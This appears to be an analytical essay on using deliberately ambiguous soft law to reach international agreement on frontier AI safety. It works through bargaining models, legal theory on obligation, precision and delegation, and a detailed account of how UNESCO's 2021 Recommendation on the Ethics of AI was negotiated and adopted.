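# Deliberately ambiguous soft law as a route to agreement on frontier AI safety, and what UNESCO's 2021 recommendation shows

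## What is the proposal, and what would count as its working?

Soft law is an international text that states adopt without making it legally binding. Diplomats use it when states cannot agree on a treaty, and they often word the disputed clauses so that each supports two or more readings. A government that would reject one reading can then accept the clause under another. The proposal is to do this deliberately for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. States that disagree about restraining these models would adopt a non-binding text that is ambiguous on the disputed points, and build on it later. The main AI precedent is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 states adopted in November 2021 through UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

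*Bridging the Gap* (2021) argued for a related idea, an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy. The term comes from legal theory and describes a deal in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. Ambiguous wording differs in that the parties agree on the words but may still disagree about what to do.

### Why not a clear treaty?

Drafts of such a treaty already exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold, set by the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Above the threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, includes best-guess numbers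 in the treaty text. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

The difficulty is getting countries to sign. *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that President Trump, in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that his country would have no part in. Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, and President Lula of Brazil had called for regulation of AI and the big technology companies. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Guterres wanted the framework to be backed by independent oversight.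 President Macron of France wanted the capacity to audit models, though he granted that a race to build frontier models had begun.

Talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have produced little more. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to launch a dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university's security centre (*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). When Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to discuss an incident-notification mechanism, but they agreed to nothing binding (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). Xi, also in Shenzhen, called for AI to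 remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

Yet the same governments do agree to softer texts. On 2 September 2026, G20 innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies, which the Washington Examiner described in *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The statement covered topics such as pro-innovation policy and workforce development, on which governments give up very little, so it is weak evidence about agreement on safety. Still, it fits the American position, which Arab News summarized in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* as accepting voluntary coordination but rejecting constraints from above.

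The London think tank Chatham House was more pessimistic in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), which argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, an ambiguous text adopted now would matter mostly because governments could make it more precise later, when they are willing to accept more.

### Declarations, recommendations and treaties

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it, and a state that breaches it violates international law. A declaration is a statement that governments issue together, often at a summit. It needs no set procedure and normally creates no legal duty.

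A UNESCO recommendation is also non-binding, but it follows a fixed procedure. The *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) went to UNESCO's member states under rules that cover both recommendations and international conventions, which are treaties. The rules are based on Article IV(4) of UNESCO's constitution, which lets a simple majority of the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, adopt a recommendation but requires two thirds for a convention. Member states must submit either one to their competent authorities within a year, even though they don't have to follow a recommendation.

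Governments also keep control of what happens next. Natorski (2025), a political scientist at Maastricht University, finds in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that companies and civil society groups take part in AI diplomacy, but states still have the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating soft law and implementing it.

Whether a text is binding and whether it is clear are separate choices. States could adopt a non-binding text with a hard numerical limit, or a binding treaty with vague terms. The proposed text would be both non-binding and ambiguous, which makes any later success hard to interpret. Governments may have accepted the text because of its wording, or simply because they could ignore it without consequences.

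### The UNESCO recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the recommendation on 23 November 2021, when the organisation had 193 member states, not including the United States, which had left at the end of 2018. The text begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles follow, including proportionality, safety and security, privacy, human oversight, and transparency. The longest part sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas, such as ethical impact assessment, data policy, labour and health. States are to apply all of it "on a voluntary basis". Government delegates negotiated the draft online in April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). *Compromise in multilateral negotiations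 and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* (Natorski, 2024) describes intense bargaining over every detail in those talks.

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the recommendation on 23 November 2021, according to UNESCO's own edition, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Some reference works give later dates. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, gives 24 November in its entry *UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, and ASIL, the American Society of International Law, gives 25 November. The 25th can't be correct, because the session ran from 9 to 24 November. ASIL's date probably comes from the presentation of the agreement in Paris on 25 November by UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, which Global Issues reported in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021).

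### Five ways of leaving a clause open

Suppose negotiators start with a firm clause, one specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a state has followed it. An invented example is "No developer may start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP until an outside evaluator has approved its safety plan." Several governments refuse to accept it. The drafters can loosen the clause in at least five ways, and people tend to call the result ambiguous in every case.

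| Form | The invented clause, rewritten | Where the room lies |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | "Frontier training runs should follow competent review." | "Competent" has two meanings |
| Vagueness | "An outside evaluator should approve the safety plan before any very large training run." | "Very large" has no sharp edge |
| Hybrid wording | "An outside evaluator should approve the safety plan before any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers should remain free to innovate without prior permission." | The two norms collide and neither ranks above the other |
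| Caveat | "Where appropriate, an outside evaluator should approve the safety plan before any run above 10²⁶ FLOP." | The state judges what is appropriate |
| Silence | "An outside evaluator should approve the safety plan before any frontier model's release." | Training has dropped out |

In the ambiguous version, one government takes "competent" to mean having legal authority and reads the clause as a licensing rule. Another takes it to mean skilled and lets the developer's own engineers do the review. No measurement of the model will settle which government is right, but a developer that trains with no review at all fails to comply under either reading.

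The vague version has only one meaning. Everyone accepts that the evaluator must come from outside and that some runs are clearly very large, so they disagree only about runs in the middle of the range. Drafters can reduce that disagreement by adding a number, but a number would leave both readings of "competent review" open.

Hybrid wording sets norms from rival positions side by side without fully ranking them. Each norm can be clear on its own, but problems arise when both apply to the same case. The recommendation as UNESCO (2021) adopted it contains a mild example. Its eleventh paragraph acknowledges possible tensions between its values and principles, and leaves them to "a contextual assessment" within the limits of human rights.

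Caveats are easier to spot than silence. The same text attaches "as appropriate" to the monitoring of AI systems and "where needed and appropriate" to new legislation, which lets a state do less while still complying. Silence gives states more latitude, since a government that wants no limits on training can sign the last version in the table and comply fully.

Some points are left open for reasons that have nothing to do with diplomacy. UNESCO's text has no single definition of AI, for the stated reason that any definition would have to change with the technology. The annotations to *A Draft of a Treaty* note that numerical limits plausibly belong outside the treaty, citing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country worked out the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Delegation of this kind resembles silence, but it gives somebody the job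 of filling the gap.

### Agreement, behaviour, answerability

Anyone who cites the UNESCO recommendation as proof that this route works is making three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

One claim is that ambiguous wording got states to agree to a text they would otherwise have refused. Good evidence would be a clause that some states opposed in an early draft and stopped opposing once it was reworded to allow a second interpretation. The number of states that adopted the text cannot show that ambiguity won them over. The claim fails if states would have accepted clearer wording anyway. It also loses most of its relevance to frontier AI if the states that matter most did not adopt the text, since a handful of countries host nearly all the leading developers.

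The claim about behaviour is that the text, once adopted, changed what states do. To test it, we have to compare what governments did with what they would have done without the text, and many already had AI policies by 2021. A law that a government drafted with UNESCO's help is stronger evidence than one that merely resembles the recommendation. A new ethics course for civil servants would be a real effect, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether soft law can slow a training run.

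Answerability is the degree to which others can show that a state broke a commitment and make it face consequences. To show a breach, they need evidence of what the state did and a reading of the clause that the state cannot plausibly disown. The consequences may be a loss of reputation or of access to something that other states control, and need not come from a court.

A text can change behaviour without answerability, for instance because ministries copy a useful template. A blunt text with only ten signatories could provide strong answerability but fail on agreement. Agreement and answerability are hard to achieve together, because the reading that allowed a government to sign is also its defence when others accuse it of a breach. Under the "competent review" clause, for example, a developer might start a huge training run after an internal check, and other states might protest that no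 public authority approved it. The developer's government could reply that it always understood the clause differently, and the record of the negotiation may well support this. The proposal needs a way round this problem to succeed, perhaps a later text that picks one reading, or a minimum requirement common to both readings that is strict enough to matter.

So the UNESCO case needs testing against each claim separately. Most people cite it for securing agreement, but success there is not evidence for the other two claims.

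### Training and deployment

A frontier AI commitment can cover training, the process that produces a model, or deployment, the use of the finished model. Training comes before the model exists, so governments cannot test the model and have to go by inputs: the chips, the electricity and the planned number of calculations. This is the main reason treaty drafts rely on compute thresholds. At deployment the model exists, so a commitment can depend on how it behaves in tests.

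Regulating training and regulating deployment require different tools. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) includes both kinds among its next steps for domestic regulation. Pre-approvals and reports on data centre usage can apply while a model is still being developed, and "release gate" regulation applies once it is ready for release. A limit on training does not replace a limit on deployment, because a model below the training threshold could still become dangerous in use. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out, the capabilities and risks of AI systems increasingly depend on the software and hardware around a model and on the computing power that runs it, as well as on the model itself.

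The timing also affects whether a breach can be undone. A government that learns of a forbidden training run halfway through can stop it. After the run, anyone with access can copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and no government can take them back once a developer has published them.

UNESCO's recommendation has no such division and no separate category for frontier models. It addresses the whole "AI system life cycle", from research, design and development through deployment and use to disassembly. Many of its duties apply at every stage, which on paper includes training. In practice, a government could act on the recommendation solely by setting rules for deployment, for example in schools and hospitals, without setting any for training.

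## Why does unclear wording help states agree?

Two governments that reject each other's preferred text may still both sign one that supports either position, if each thinks its own reading has a decent chance of winning later. This is the main reason unclear wording helps states agree. Most academic work on soft law tries to explain its non-binding form, not unclear wording.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

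Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe international agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds states. Precision is how unambiguously the rules define the conduct that they require, permit or forbid. Delegation is how much authority states give to third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, resolve disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each is a matter of degree, and negotiators can in principle combine any level of one with any level of the others. Here are some of their examples, with each dimension simplified to a rough rating:

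| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Ozone Convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Original competition rules of the European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
| Agenda 21, the Rio plan on environment and development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
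| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

The Vienna Convention imposed binding treaty duties, but most of its substantive commitments were general, and some did little more than urge states to act. The Helsinki Final Act was nearly the opposite, explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. UNESCO's recommendation is low on both obligation and precision.

An agreement's ratings can change as states add to it. Two years after the Vienna Convention, states adopted the much more precise Montreal Protocol. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a closer parallel to the frontier AI proposal, because it was non-binding and rather imprecise when the UN adopted it in 1948. In 1966, many of its ideas went into a binding treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but an 18-year delay would be very long for frontier AI.

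Precision can matter even when a text has no legal force. In 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear missiles, but the United States never ratified it. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, recount that both sides still followed its rules for several years, each on condition that the other did. Because the rules were specific, President Reagan could accuse the Soviet Union in June 1985 of testing a missile the agreement prohibited, the SS-X-25. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, notes that the Soviet Union rejected such charges and made counterclaims. The clear text didn't settle the dispute, but the two governments were arguing about a missile rather than the meaning of a word.

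Some scholars confuse matters by using "soft law" for any instrument with imprecise obligations. Guzman and Meyer reject this minority usage.

### Why choose a non-binding form?

A treaty makes a promise more credible because the state stakes its reputation on keeping it, but governments often prefer to stake less. According to Lipson, they choose informal agreements to avoid a visible national pledge and the politics of ratification, to move quickly and quietly, and to keep the option of changing or abandoning the deal. Such agreements can still cover extremely important matters, as the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis did. But a short, clear informal promise would serve all of these purposes at least as well as an ambiguous one, unless the clear wording took too long to negotiate.

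Guzman and Meyer find the practice more puzzling. They point out that it would be surprising if General Motors negotiated a contract with its major suppliers and then declared it unenforceable, yet states do this all the time. They offer four explanations.

One reason states choose soft law is coordination. When no state will have a reason to deviate, any agreed rule will do, and officials may find a non-binding one easier to conclude. For example, 27 members harmonize ship inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control. Ambiguity would do harm here because coordination requires everyone to follow the same rule.

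Another explanation is loss avoidance. In a domestic contract, the party in breach pays damages to the other. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation, but nobody gains what it lost. A treaty therefore benefits the parties when it deters a breach, but leaves them worse off when one of them breaches anyway. If they expect enough breaches despite the treaty, they do better with soft law.

Guzman and Meyer call the third explanation delegation, though it has little to do with giving powers to a court. States may expect a rule to go out of date and doubt that they could renegotiate it. Soft law makes it easier for a leading state to depart from the rule openly and invite the others to follow. For example, the guidelines of the 45-state Nuclear Suppliers Group clearly prohibited civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States negotiated a deal with India anyway in 2005–2006, and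 the group acquiesced in September 2008. This explanation fits AI quite well because rules on AI date quickly, but changing rules this way favours powerful states. Guzman and Meyer concede that the other states may accept a change that leaves them worse off if the leading state can credibly threaten never to return to the old rule.

Only their last explanation, "international common law", relies on vague wording. States that want deep cooperation settle for a vague binding rule and set up a tribunal to interpret it. The tribunal's rulings bind only the parties to each case, but they shape what every state expects the rule to require. For instance, the UN Charter gave the International Court of Justice little guidance on when one state may use force to defend another. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court decided that a state may do so only after an armed attack.

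A text like UNESCO's has neither the binding rule nor the tribunal. So these theories give good reasons to want a non-binding text on frontier AI, but to explain why its words should be unclear, we have to look at the bargaining.

### A bargain in numbers

Return to the "competent review" clause. State A wants the strict reading (licensing), and state B wants the loose one (self-review by developers). Suppose the two outcomes have these values, in arbitrary units:

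| Outcome | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Both states follow the strict reading | +6 | −4 |
| Both states follow the loose reading | −2 | +3 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

A loses under the loose reading because it has endorsed a weak standard, which B's developers can then cite in their defence. Neither clear text can pass, since B refuses one that plainly requires licences and A refuses one that plainly allows self-review.

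If the text stays ambiguous and both states expect the strict reading to prevail with probability *p*, A's expected gain from signing is 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 2, which is at least zero when *p* is 0.25 or more. B's expected gain is −4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 7*p*, which is at least zero when *p* is no more than 3/7, about 0.43. Both states therefore prefer the ambiguous text to no deal when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.43. At *p* = 1/3, for example, each expects to gain two thirds of a unit.

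This range exists only if the product of the two possible gains is at least as large as the product of the two possible losses. Here the gains multiply to 6 × 3 = 18 and the losses to 2 × 4 = 8, so the range exists. If B would lose 10 units under the strict reading instead of 4, the losses multiply to 20 and the range disappears, because A still needs *p* to be at least 0.25 but B now needs it to be below about 0.23. A government that thinks it would lose the lead in AI under a strict reading may be in this position.

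The calculation also treats a state as indifferent between a gamble and its average result. Guzman and Meyer defend this assumption on the grounds that states have thousands of legal commitments, so that good and bad luck roughly cancel out. I would not extend that to frontier AI without hesitation,

 because a single commitment there could be too large for luck elsewhere to offset. The more a government fears its worst case, the narrower the range becomes.

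A could also offer B a concession in return for a clear rule. The strict reading leaves the two states 2 units better off in total, and the loose reading only 1. If A gave B a trade concession worth 5 units in return for a plain licensing rule, each would gain 1 unit, more than the ambiguous text offers. This is an example of the Coase theorem, which Guzman and Meyer apply to treaties. Without transaction costs, states would choose the terms with the greatest joint value and divide the gains through concessions. In their hypothetical example, the United States offers better treatment of illegal immigrants in return for tougher environmental standards in Mexico. A clear compromise, such as requiring licences for only the largest runs, might also satisfy both sides.

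Ambiguity is therefore a second-best solution. It makes sense when the disputed point is hard to compromise on, when neither side has a suitable concession to offer, or when both governments need to tell their own public that they gave nothing up.

### What if the two sides expect different things?

Suppose A puts the chance of the strict reading at 0.7 and B puts it at 0.1. A expects to gain 8 × 0.7 − 2 = 3.6, and B expects to gain 3 − 7 × 0.1 = 2.3. Both are far more willing to sign than they were at *p* = 1/3. But together they expect 5.9 units, and no reading gives them more than 2, so one of them will get less than it expects. That state would have done better not to sign, since B ends up at −4 if the strict reading is adopted and A ends up at −2 if the loose one is.

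Optimism can make even an unlikely deal possible. If the strict reading leaves B 10 units worse off, the two states will not both sign at any shared estimate of the chance that it prevails. But if B puts that chance at 0.1, it still expects to gain 1.7 units. These deals are the most likely to end in recriminations.

In 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement on relations between their countries. Lipson describes it as vague and ambiguous, and says it gave the false impression that the United States accepted the Soviet position on peaceful coexistence and on competition in other regions. The political scientist Alexander George called these parts "a pseudoagreement".

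### What if nobody ever settles the reading?

In the discussion so far, one reading always prevails eventually. Within a country, a court can fill the gaps in an incomplete contract, but Lipson argues that incomplete international agreements stay incomplete because they are beyond the reach of international courts. The *Nicaragua* ruling suggests that his claim is too strong for some treaties, but it seems about right for a non-binding text.

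If nobody settles what the text means, A licenses its developers, as it already wanted to, and B lets its developers review themselves. The text constrains neither, so both end up roughly where they would have been without a deal. They may still sign, because signing has small benefits of its own, such as good publicity. If these benefits are worth half a unit and there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone ever settles the meaning, B expects 0.1 × (−4) + 0.5 = +0.1 even if it is certain it would lose the argument, so it signs. A, if equally sure of losing, expects +0.3 and signs too.

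Unanimous adoption does not show an outsider whether the states made a reasonable bet, misjudged each other or expected the words never to matter. How hard they bargained is a somewhat better clue. Natorski's account of intense bargaining at UNESCO suggests that delegates thought the words might matter, though diplomats may also fight over wording out of habit or to avoid setting a precedent.

Whether a vague clause gets a settled meaning depends largely on whether states delegate its interpretation to a court or other institution. Abbott and colleagues describe imprecise rules combined with strong delegation as a common and effective response to uncertainty. Europe's original competition rules were mostly imprecise, but the European courts, the Commission and the Council gradually built a detailed body of law on them. Without such institutions, the practice of the most powerful states will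 probably determine what a clause means. For frontier AI, those are the few countries with leading developers, so other governments should not assume that an open clause gives their reading an equal chance of prevailing.

### Agreement on practice without agreement on reasons

Ambiguous wording differs from an incompletely theorized agreement, though the two are easily confused. Sunstein (1995) developed the latter idea in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* to explain how people resolve legal controversies. When people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular, agreeing on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it. Diplomats who make a clause ambiguous move in the opposite direction, from a particular they disagree about to something more abstract.

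For example, one government might fear that rivals will steal its developers' models, while another fears that terrorists will misuse them. Both could accept a rule that developers must keep the weights of frontier models on secured servers. Asked separately what the rule requires of a given company, the two governments would give the same answer, even though they accept the rule for different reasons, whereas they would give different answers about what "competent review" requires.

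In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy, but they were writing about researchers and advocates, not states. They wanted to bring together people who worry about near-term harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about more advanced AI in the longer term. They think such an agreement suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is caution about publishing research that others could misuse, which some people would support because of crime and misinformation, and others because of the long-term risks of developing advanced AI in the open.

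This does not extend easily from researchers to states. Two groups of researchers can disagree about reasons while both benefit from the same policy. States A and B disagree because each loses under the other's reading, so setting aside their philosophies would not end the disagreement. An incompletely theorized agreement needs a clear text that both sides prefer to no deal, and no such text existed in the numerical example.

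Such agreements can also break down. *Bridging the Gap* warns that the parties may not know where their practical agreement ends, because they never examined their underlying disagreement. Suppose a developer in the example above asks for an exemption to publish its model's weights. The government that fears theft may not mind, since the owner is giving the model away, but the government that fears terrorists will object.

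Stix and Maas also warn that a carelessly worded agreement may settle on a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", when it should have specified something like a certification scheme with named safety tests. They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because it makes the disagreement harder to discuss openly and produces no concrete policy. They recommend staying close to actionable policies, so their argument offers little support for deliberate ambiguity.

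### Is open meaning always a defect?

Contrary to the explanations above, Linsenmaier, Schmidt and Spandler (2021) argue in *On the meaning(s) of norms* that better drafting or easier bargaining cannot remove ambiguity. Drawing on Wittgenstein, they argue that words get their meaning from how people use them, and that states use the same words in different legal, political and cultural settings, so several readings will coexist however carefully diplomats write. Adding detail gives states more words to interpret. Their example is the ban on torture, one of the strongest rules in international law. States have tried many times to specify it, but the US administration still tried to redefine it during the "war on terror".

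Probably no clause is perfectly clear, but some are much clearer than others. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, states could argue about whether several shorter runs count as one, but not about whether a single run of 10²⁸ FLOP exceeds the limit. Negotiators can therefore decide how many cases the ambiguity affects.

Linsenmaier and colleagues also collect arguments for leaving meaning open. They cite Widmaier and Glanville's *The benefits of norm ambiguity* (2015), a study of the Responsibility to Protect (the norm that states should protect populations from mass atrocities), for the point that precision can put states off joining. Governments may see a precise regime as inflexible or as imposed by powerful outsiders. They also cite research by Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky on human rights treaties, which found that precise obligations make states more likely to enter reservations, formal statements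 exempting them from part of a treaty. This supports the claim that open wording makes it easier to join. But a state that relies on a loose reading can avoid a duty without disclosing it, as it would have to do in a reservation.

They also claim, more ambitiously, that ambiguity has moral value, because people hold different ideas of what is good and just, and a norm with several readings leaves room for those differences. They still rule out some readings, such as one that would take the ban on the use of force to permit aggressive war.

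Linsenmaier and colleagues think that how states handle rival readings matters most. States can argue until their views converge, ask a court, or try to impose a reading, alone or with like-minded partners. They can also make a practical arrangement for the case at hand and leave the general question open. The UN and the African Union did this in Darfur, where they set up a joint mission despite disagreeing about how to divide authority over African security. Linsenmaier and colleagues are most sympathetic to this approach, though they admit that it is volatile and unsuited to problems that need long-term engagement. It might work for an AI incident that two governments have to contain together, but it looks much less suitable for limits on training, which states would have to observe continuously.

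The UN talks on cybersecurity show both the appeal and the drawback of open wording. In 2013, a group of governmental experts agreed that international law applies to cyberspace, but not on how it applies. Linsenmaier and colleagues call this agreement a major breakthrough. Western states held that the right of self-defence covers cyberattacks, and China strongly opposed this. In 2017 a later group failed to agree on a report, and the process resumed only in 2019. Spandler and Linsenmaier, in *The Meaning(s) of Norms in a Post-Hegemonic World*, use the same talks to argue that governance can work while accommodating ambiguity, and should accommodate it because this lets states keep disagreeing peacefully. Yet they describe the UN's attempt to build a legal framework as a failure. The case is decent evidence that talks can survive an unresolved disagreement, but poor evidence that open wording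 leads to restraint.

The main objection to open wording is that it hides disagreement. A government may plan around a commitment that the other side never thought it had made. Adoption may also reduce the pressure to keep talking. *Bridging the Gap* notes that a premature agreement on one policy can cut short the discussion that would have led everyone to a better one. How serious this is depends on what the negotiators knew. In the first version of the numerical example, A and B shared an estimate of the odds and knew that they were gambling, so the wording misled only outsiders. When A's estimate was 0.7 and B's was 0.1, it misled the governments themselves. Delegates could find out which situation they are in by asking each government, before adoption, how it would apply the clause to a few invented cases, but the answers might prevent agreement on the text.

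## How did UNESCO get 193 states to adopt one text?

The recommendation took two years to produce, but governments negotiated with each other for only about two months of that time. Their experts first met online on 26 April 2021 and agreed on a draft on 25 June. The chair secured this agreement largely by limiting what delegates could propose and when, so a good part of it owed little to ambiguous wording.

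| Stage | Dates | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Expert drafting | March–May 2020 | 24 independent experts |
| Public consultation | June–August 2020 | More than 800 online responses, and about 1,000 people at meetings and workshops |
| Written comments from governments | September–December 2020 | 48 member states and 2 observers |
| Two formal sessions | 26–30 April and 21–25 June 2021 | About 300 participants, for 102 member states and 49 observers |
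| Informal talks between the sessions | May–June 2021 | 130 experts from 70 countries |
| Adoption | 23 November 2021 | The General Conference of 193 member states |

### From mandate to draft

In November 2019, the General Conference asked the Director-General to prepare a text on AI ethics "in the form of a recommendation", so states agreed that the text would be non-binding before anyone drafted it. They also scheduled two intergovernmental meetings for 2021, according to UNESCO's *Outcomes of the 40th General Conference 12-27 November 2019*. The document describes consensus as the organisation's preferred way of deciding even the most sensitive topics.

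The timetable was tight. An older edition of UNESCO's rules of procedure sets deadlines by counting back from the opening of the session that will vote. For a session opening on 9 November 2021, governments had to receive a preliminary report by 9 September 2020 and send comments by 9 January 2021. A revised text had to follow by 9 April, and a committee of government experts had to meet by 9 July. The actual dates met these deadlines, sometimes by only a week or two. The General Conference meets every two years, so a missed deadline could have delayed adoption until 2023 unless two thirds of the Conference agreed to waive the rule. Any government that wanted a text soon therefore had a reason to settle by the end of June.

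The Director-General appointed the 24 experts, balanced by region, in March 2020. They worked online because of the pandemic, and in about six weeks they wrote UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May. The public consultation that followed produced more than 50,000 comments, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Other UN bodies sent a joint contribution, described in UNSCEB's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*. The experts had about a month to revise their text in response, so they can't have discussed more than a small share of the comments individually.

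Governments received the new draft in September, and UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 working the governments' comments into it. They sent out the revised draft in March, according to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021). It made around 100 detailed policy recommendations to governments, according to *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), an April assessment by the digital rights group GPD.

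This order gave the experts' text an advantage. Delegates had one text in front of them instead of rival drafts from opposing blocs. A government that wanted to change a paragraph had to win over the others, and those that liked it as written could wait.

### The chair's method

In five days in April, delegates got through about the first 25 of 141 paragraphs. At that pace, the rest would have taken more than four weeks, but the June session lasted only one week.

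The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, proposed four criteria for the amendments that delegates would discuss, and all the member states present accepted them. UNESCO's rapporteur, Linda Geingos of Namibia, listed them in the final report on the talks. An amendment had to be highly important to the country concerned, deal with the substance of the text, and preserve "the effectiveness of this non-binding instrument". The fourth criterion excluded matters of style, issues that delegates had already debated, and issues that another part of the text might cover. The criterion on effectiveness helped governments that wanted a strong text, since they could object that a proposed caveat would weaken it. The fourth criterion helped those that had won earlier debates, since it barred amendments that would reopen them.

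For the remaining paragraphs, Al Mulla moved the work into informal talks between the two sessions. UNESCO's staff had collected the proposed amendments in one document by 31 May. Delegates discussed more than 300 amendments to paragraphs 26 to 134 in just over 40 hours, over 12 days spread across three weeks. That averages about eight minutes per amendment, but some paragraphs took many hours, so most amendments must have got much less. UNESCO's Executive Board had also recommended informal talks for its own virtual sessions because negotiating a text online could be slow and complicated (*209 EX/Decisions*).

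Only the plenary, the formal meeting of all the delegations, could make decisions. This made it easier for governments to concede points in the informal talks, because they could still take the concessions back, and some did reopen issues in June. But largely the same people attended both, and the plenary approved most paragraphs one by one as the informal talks had left them. Without that overlap, the plenary could easily undo a compromise. In April, for example, it refused to approve a working group's list of grounds for non-discrimination, which delegates then accepted in the informal talks a few weeks later.

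The chair refused to consider new amendments after the deadline. Iran proposed citing the Tunis Agenda, a 2005 UN agreement on the information society, in the preamble, but submitted the proposal too late for discussion. In June, Russia asked for changes to the paragraphs on ethical impact assessment and on assessing how ready countries are for AI. The chair insisted that delegates could reopen only amendments already submitted, and had Russia's concern recorded in the report instead.

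Diplomats put square brackets around text they have not yet agreed on, so they can come back to it later. Delegates left five paragraphs in brackets in April. They settled two by copying in the agreed list of grounds for non-discrimination, and a third by deleting a word so that the paragraph covered more kinds of AI system. They approved the last two in their original form, one after governments withdrew their amendments.

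Delegates withdrew many other amendments too. They often dropped a proposal that nobody else supported, or stopped insisting on it. Geingos credits their flexibility, but they also had little to gain by holding out. Under UNESCO's rules, each member government has one vote at such a meeting, so one or two governments could have demanded a vote but would probably have lost it.

When an isolated government would not drop a request, the others sometimes offered to address it in the preamble. Iran, for example, wanted the text's final paragraph to mention the UN Charter, and got a separate line near the start of the preamble instead. Delegates also moved three preamble paragraphs, which mostly listed other bodies' reports and AI initiatives, into an annex to the meeting's report.

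### Recorded concerns

A government could also let a paragraph pass and have its disagreement noted in UNESCO's final report. By a count of the report, Russia did this on seven points and Iran on six. Britain, Singapore, Japan, Poland and Morocco each had a view recorded once or twice. The report does not name China, although Geingos attributes some objections only to "some Member States".

Governments used these notes in different ways. Russia and Iran noted that their laws had no category of whistle-blower, so the provision on protecting whistle-blowers would be meaningless there. In effect, they gave notice that they would not act on it. In another note, Iran stated that it understood the "multi-stakeholder approach" in the sense of the Tunis Agenda, the document it had failed to get into the preamble. Japan wanted to keep open the question of whether AI systems might one day have legal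 personality.

Recording a concern is almost the reverse of using ambiguous wording, because the text stays as the majority wants it and the disagreement is stated openly. Everyone can also still speak of consensus. When Russia and Iran failed to amend a paragraph on open data, Geingos wrote that the meeting had rejected their proposal "by consensus", and in the next sentence noted Russia's concern about the paragraph. Neither the rejected proposal nor the concern appears in the recommendation itself.

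### "Non-binding" as an argument

Many states stressed during the talks that the text was entirely voluntary, as GPD noted in a follow-up that August. Some governments therefore wanted it to state that they were free to ignore it, while others thought it could be strong because nobody had to follow it.

For example, Russia and Iran wanted to amend the text on open data to add a reference to domestic legislation. A large majority refused, because a non-binding text would leave each country's laws in place anyway, and because delegates had already agreed not to weaken the text.

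Russia then proposed adding "on a voluntary basis" to the part of the preamble that asks states to apply the recommendation. The experts' 2020 drafts had no such phrase there. Several governments thought it went without saying, but they accepted it. The last debate was about how strongly to address businesses and other non-state actors. The majority used the concession to argue that there was less reason to soften a text that was now explicitly non-binding. Russia recorded a reservation that it might have difficulty implementing some parts.

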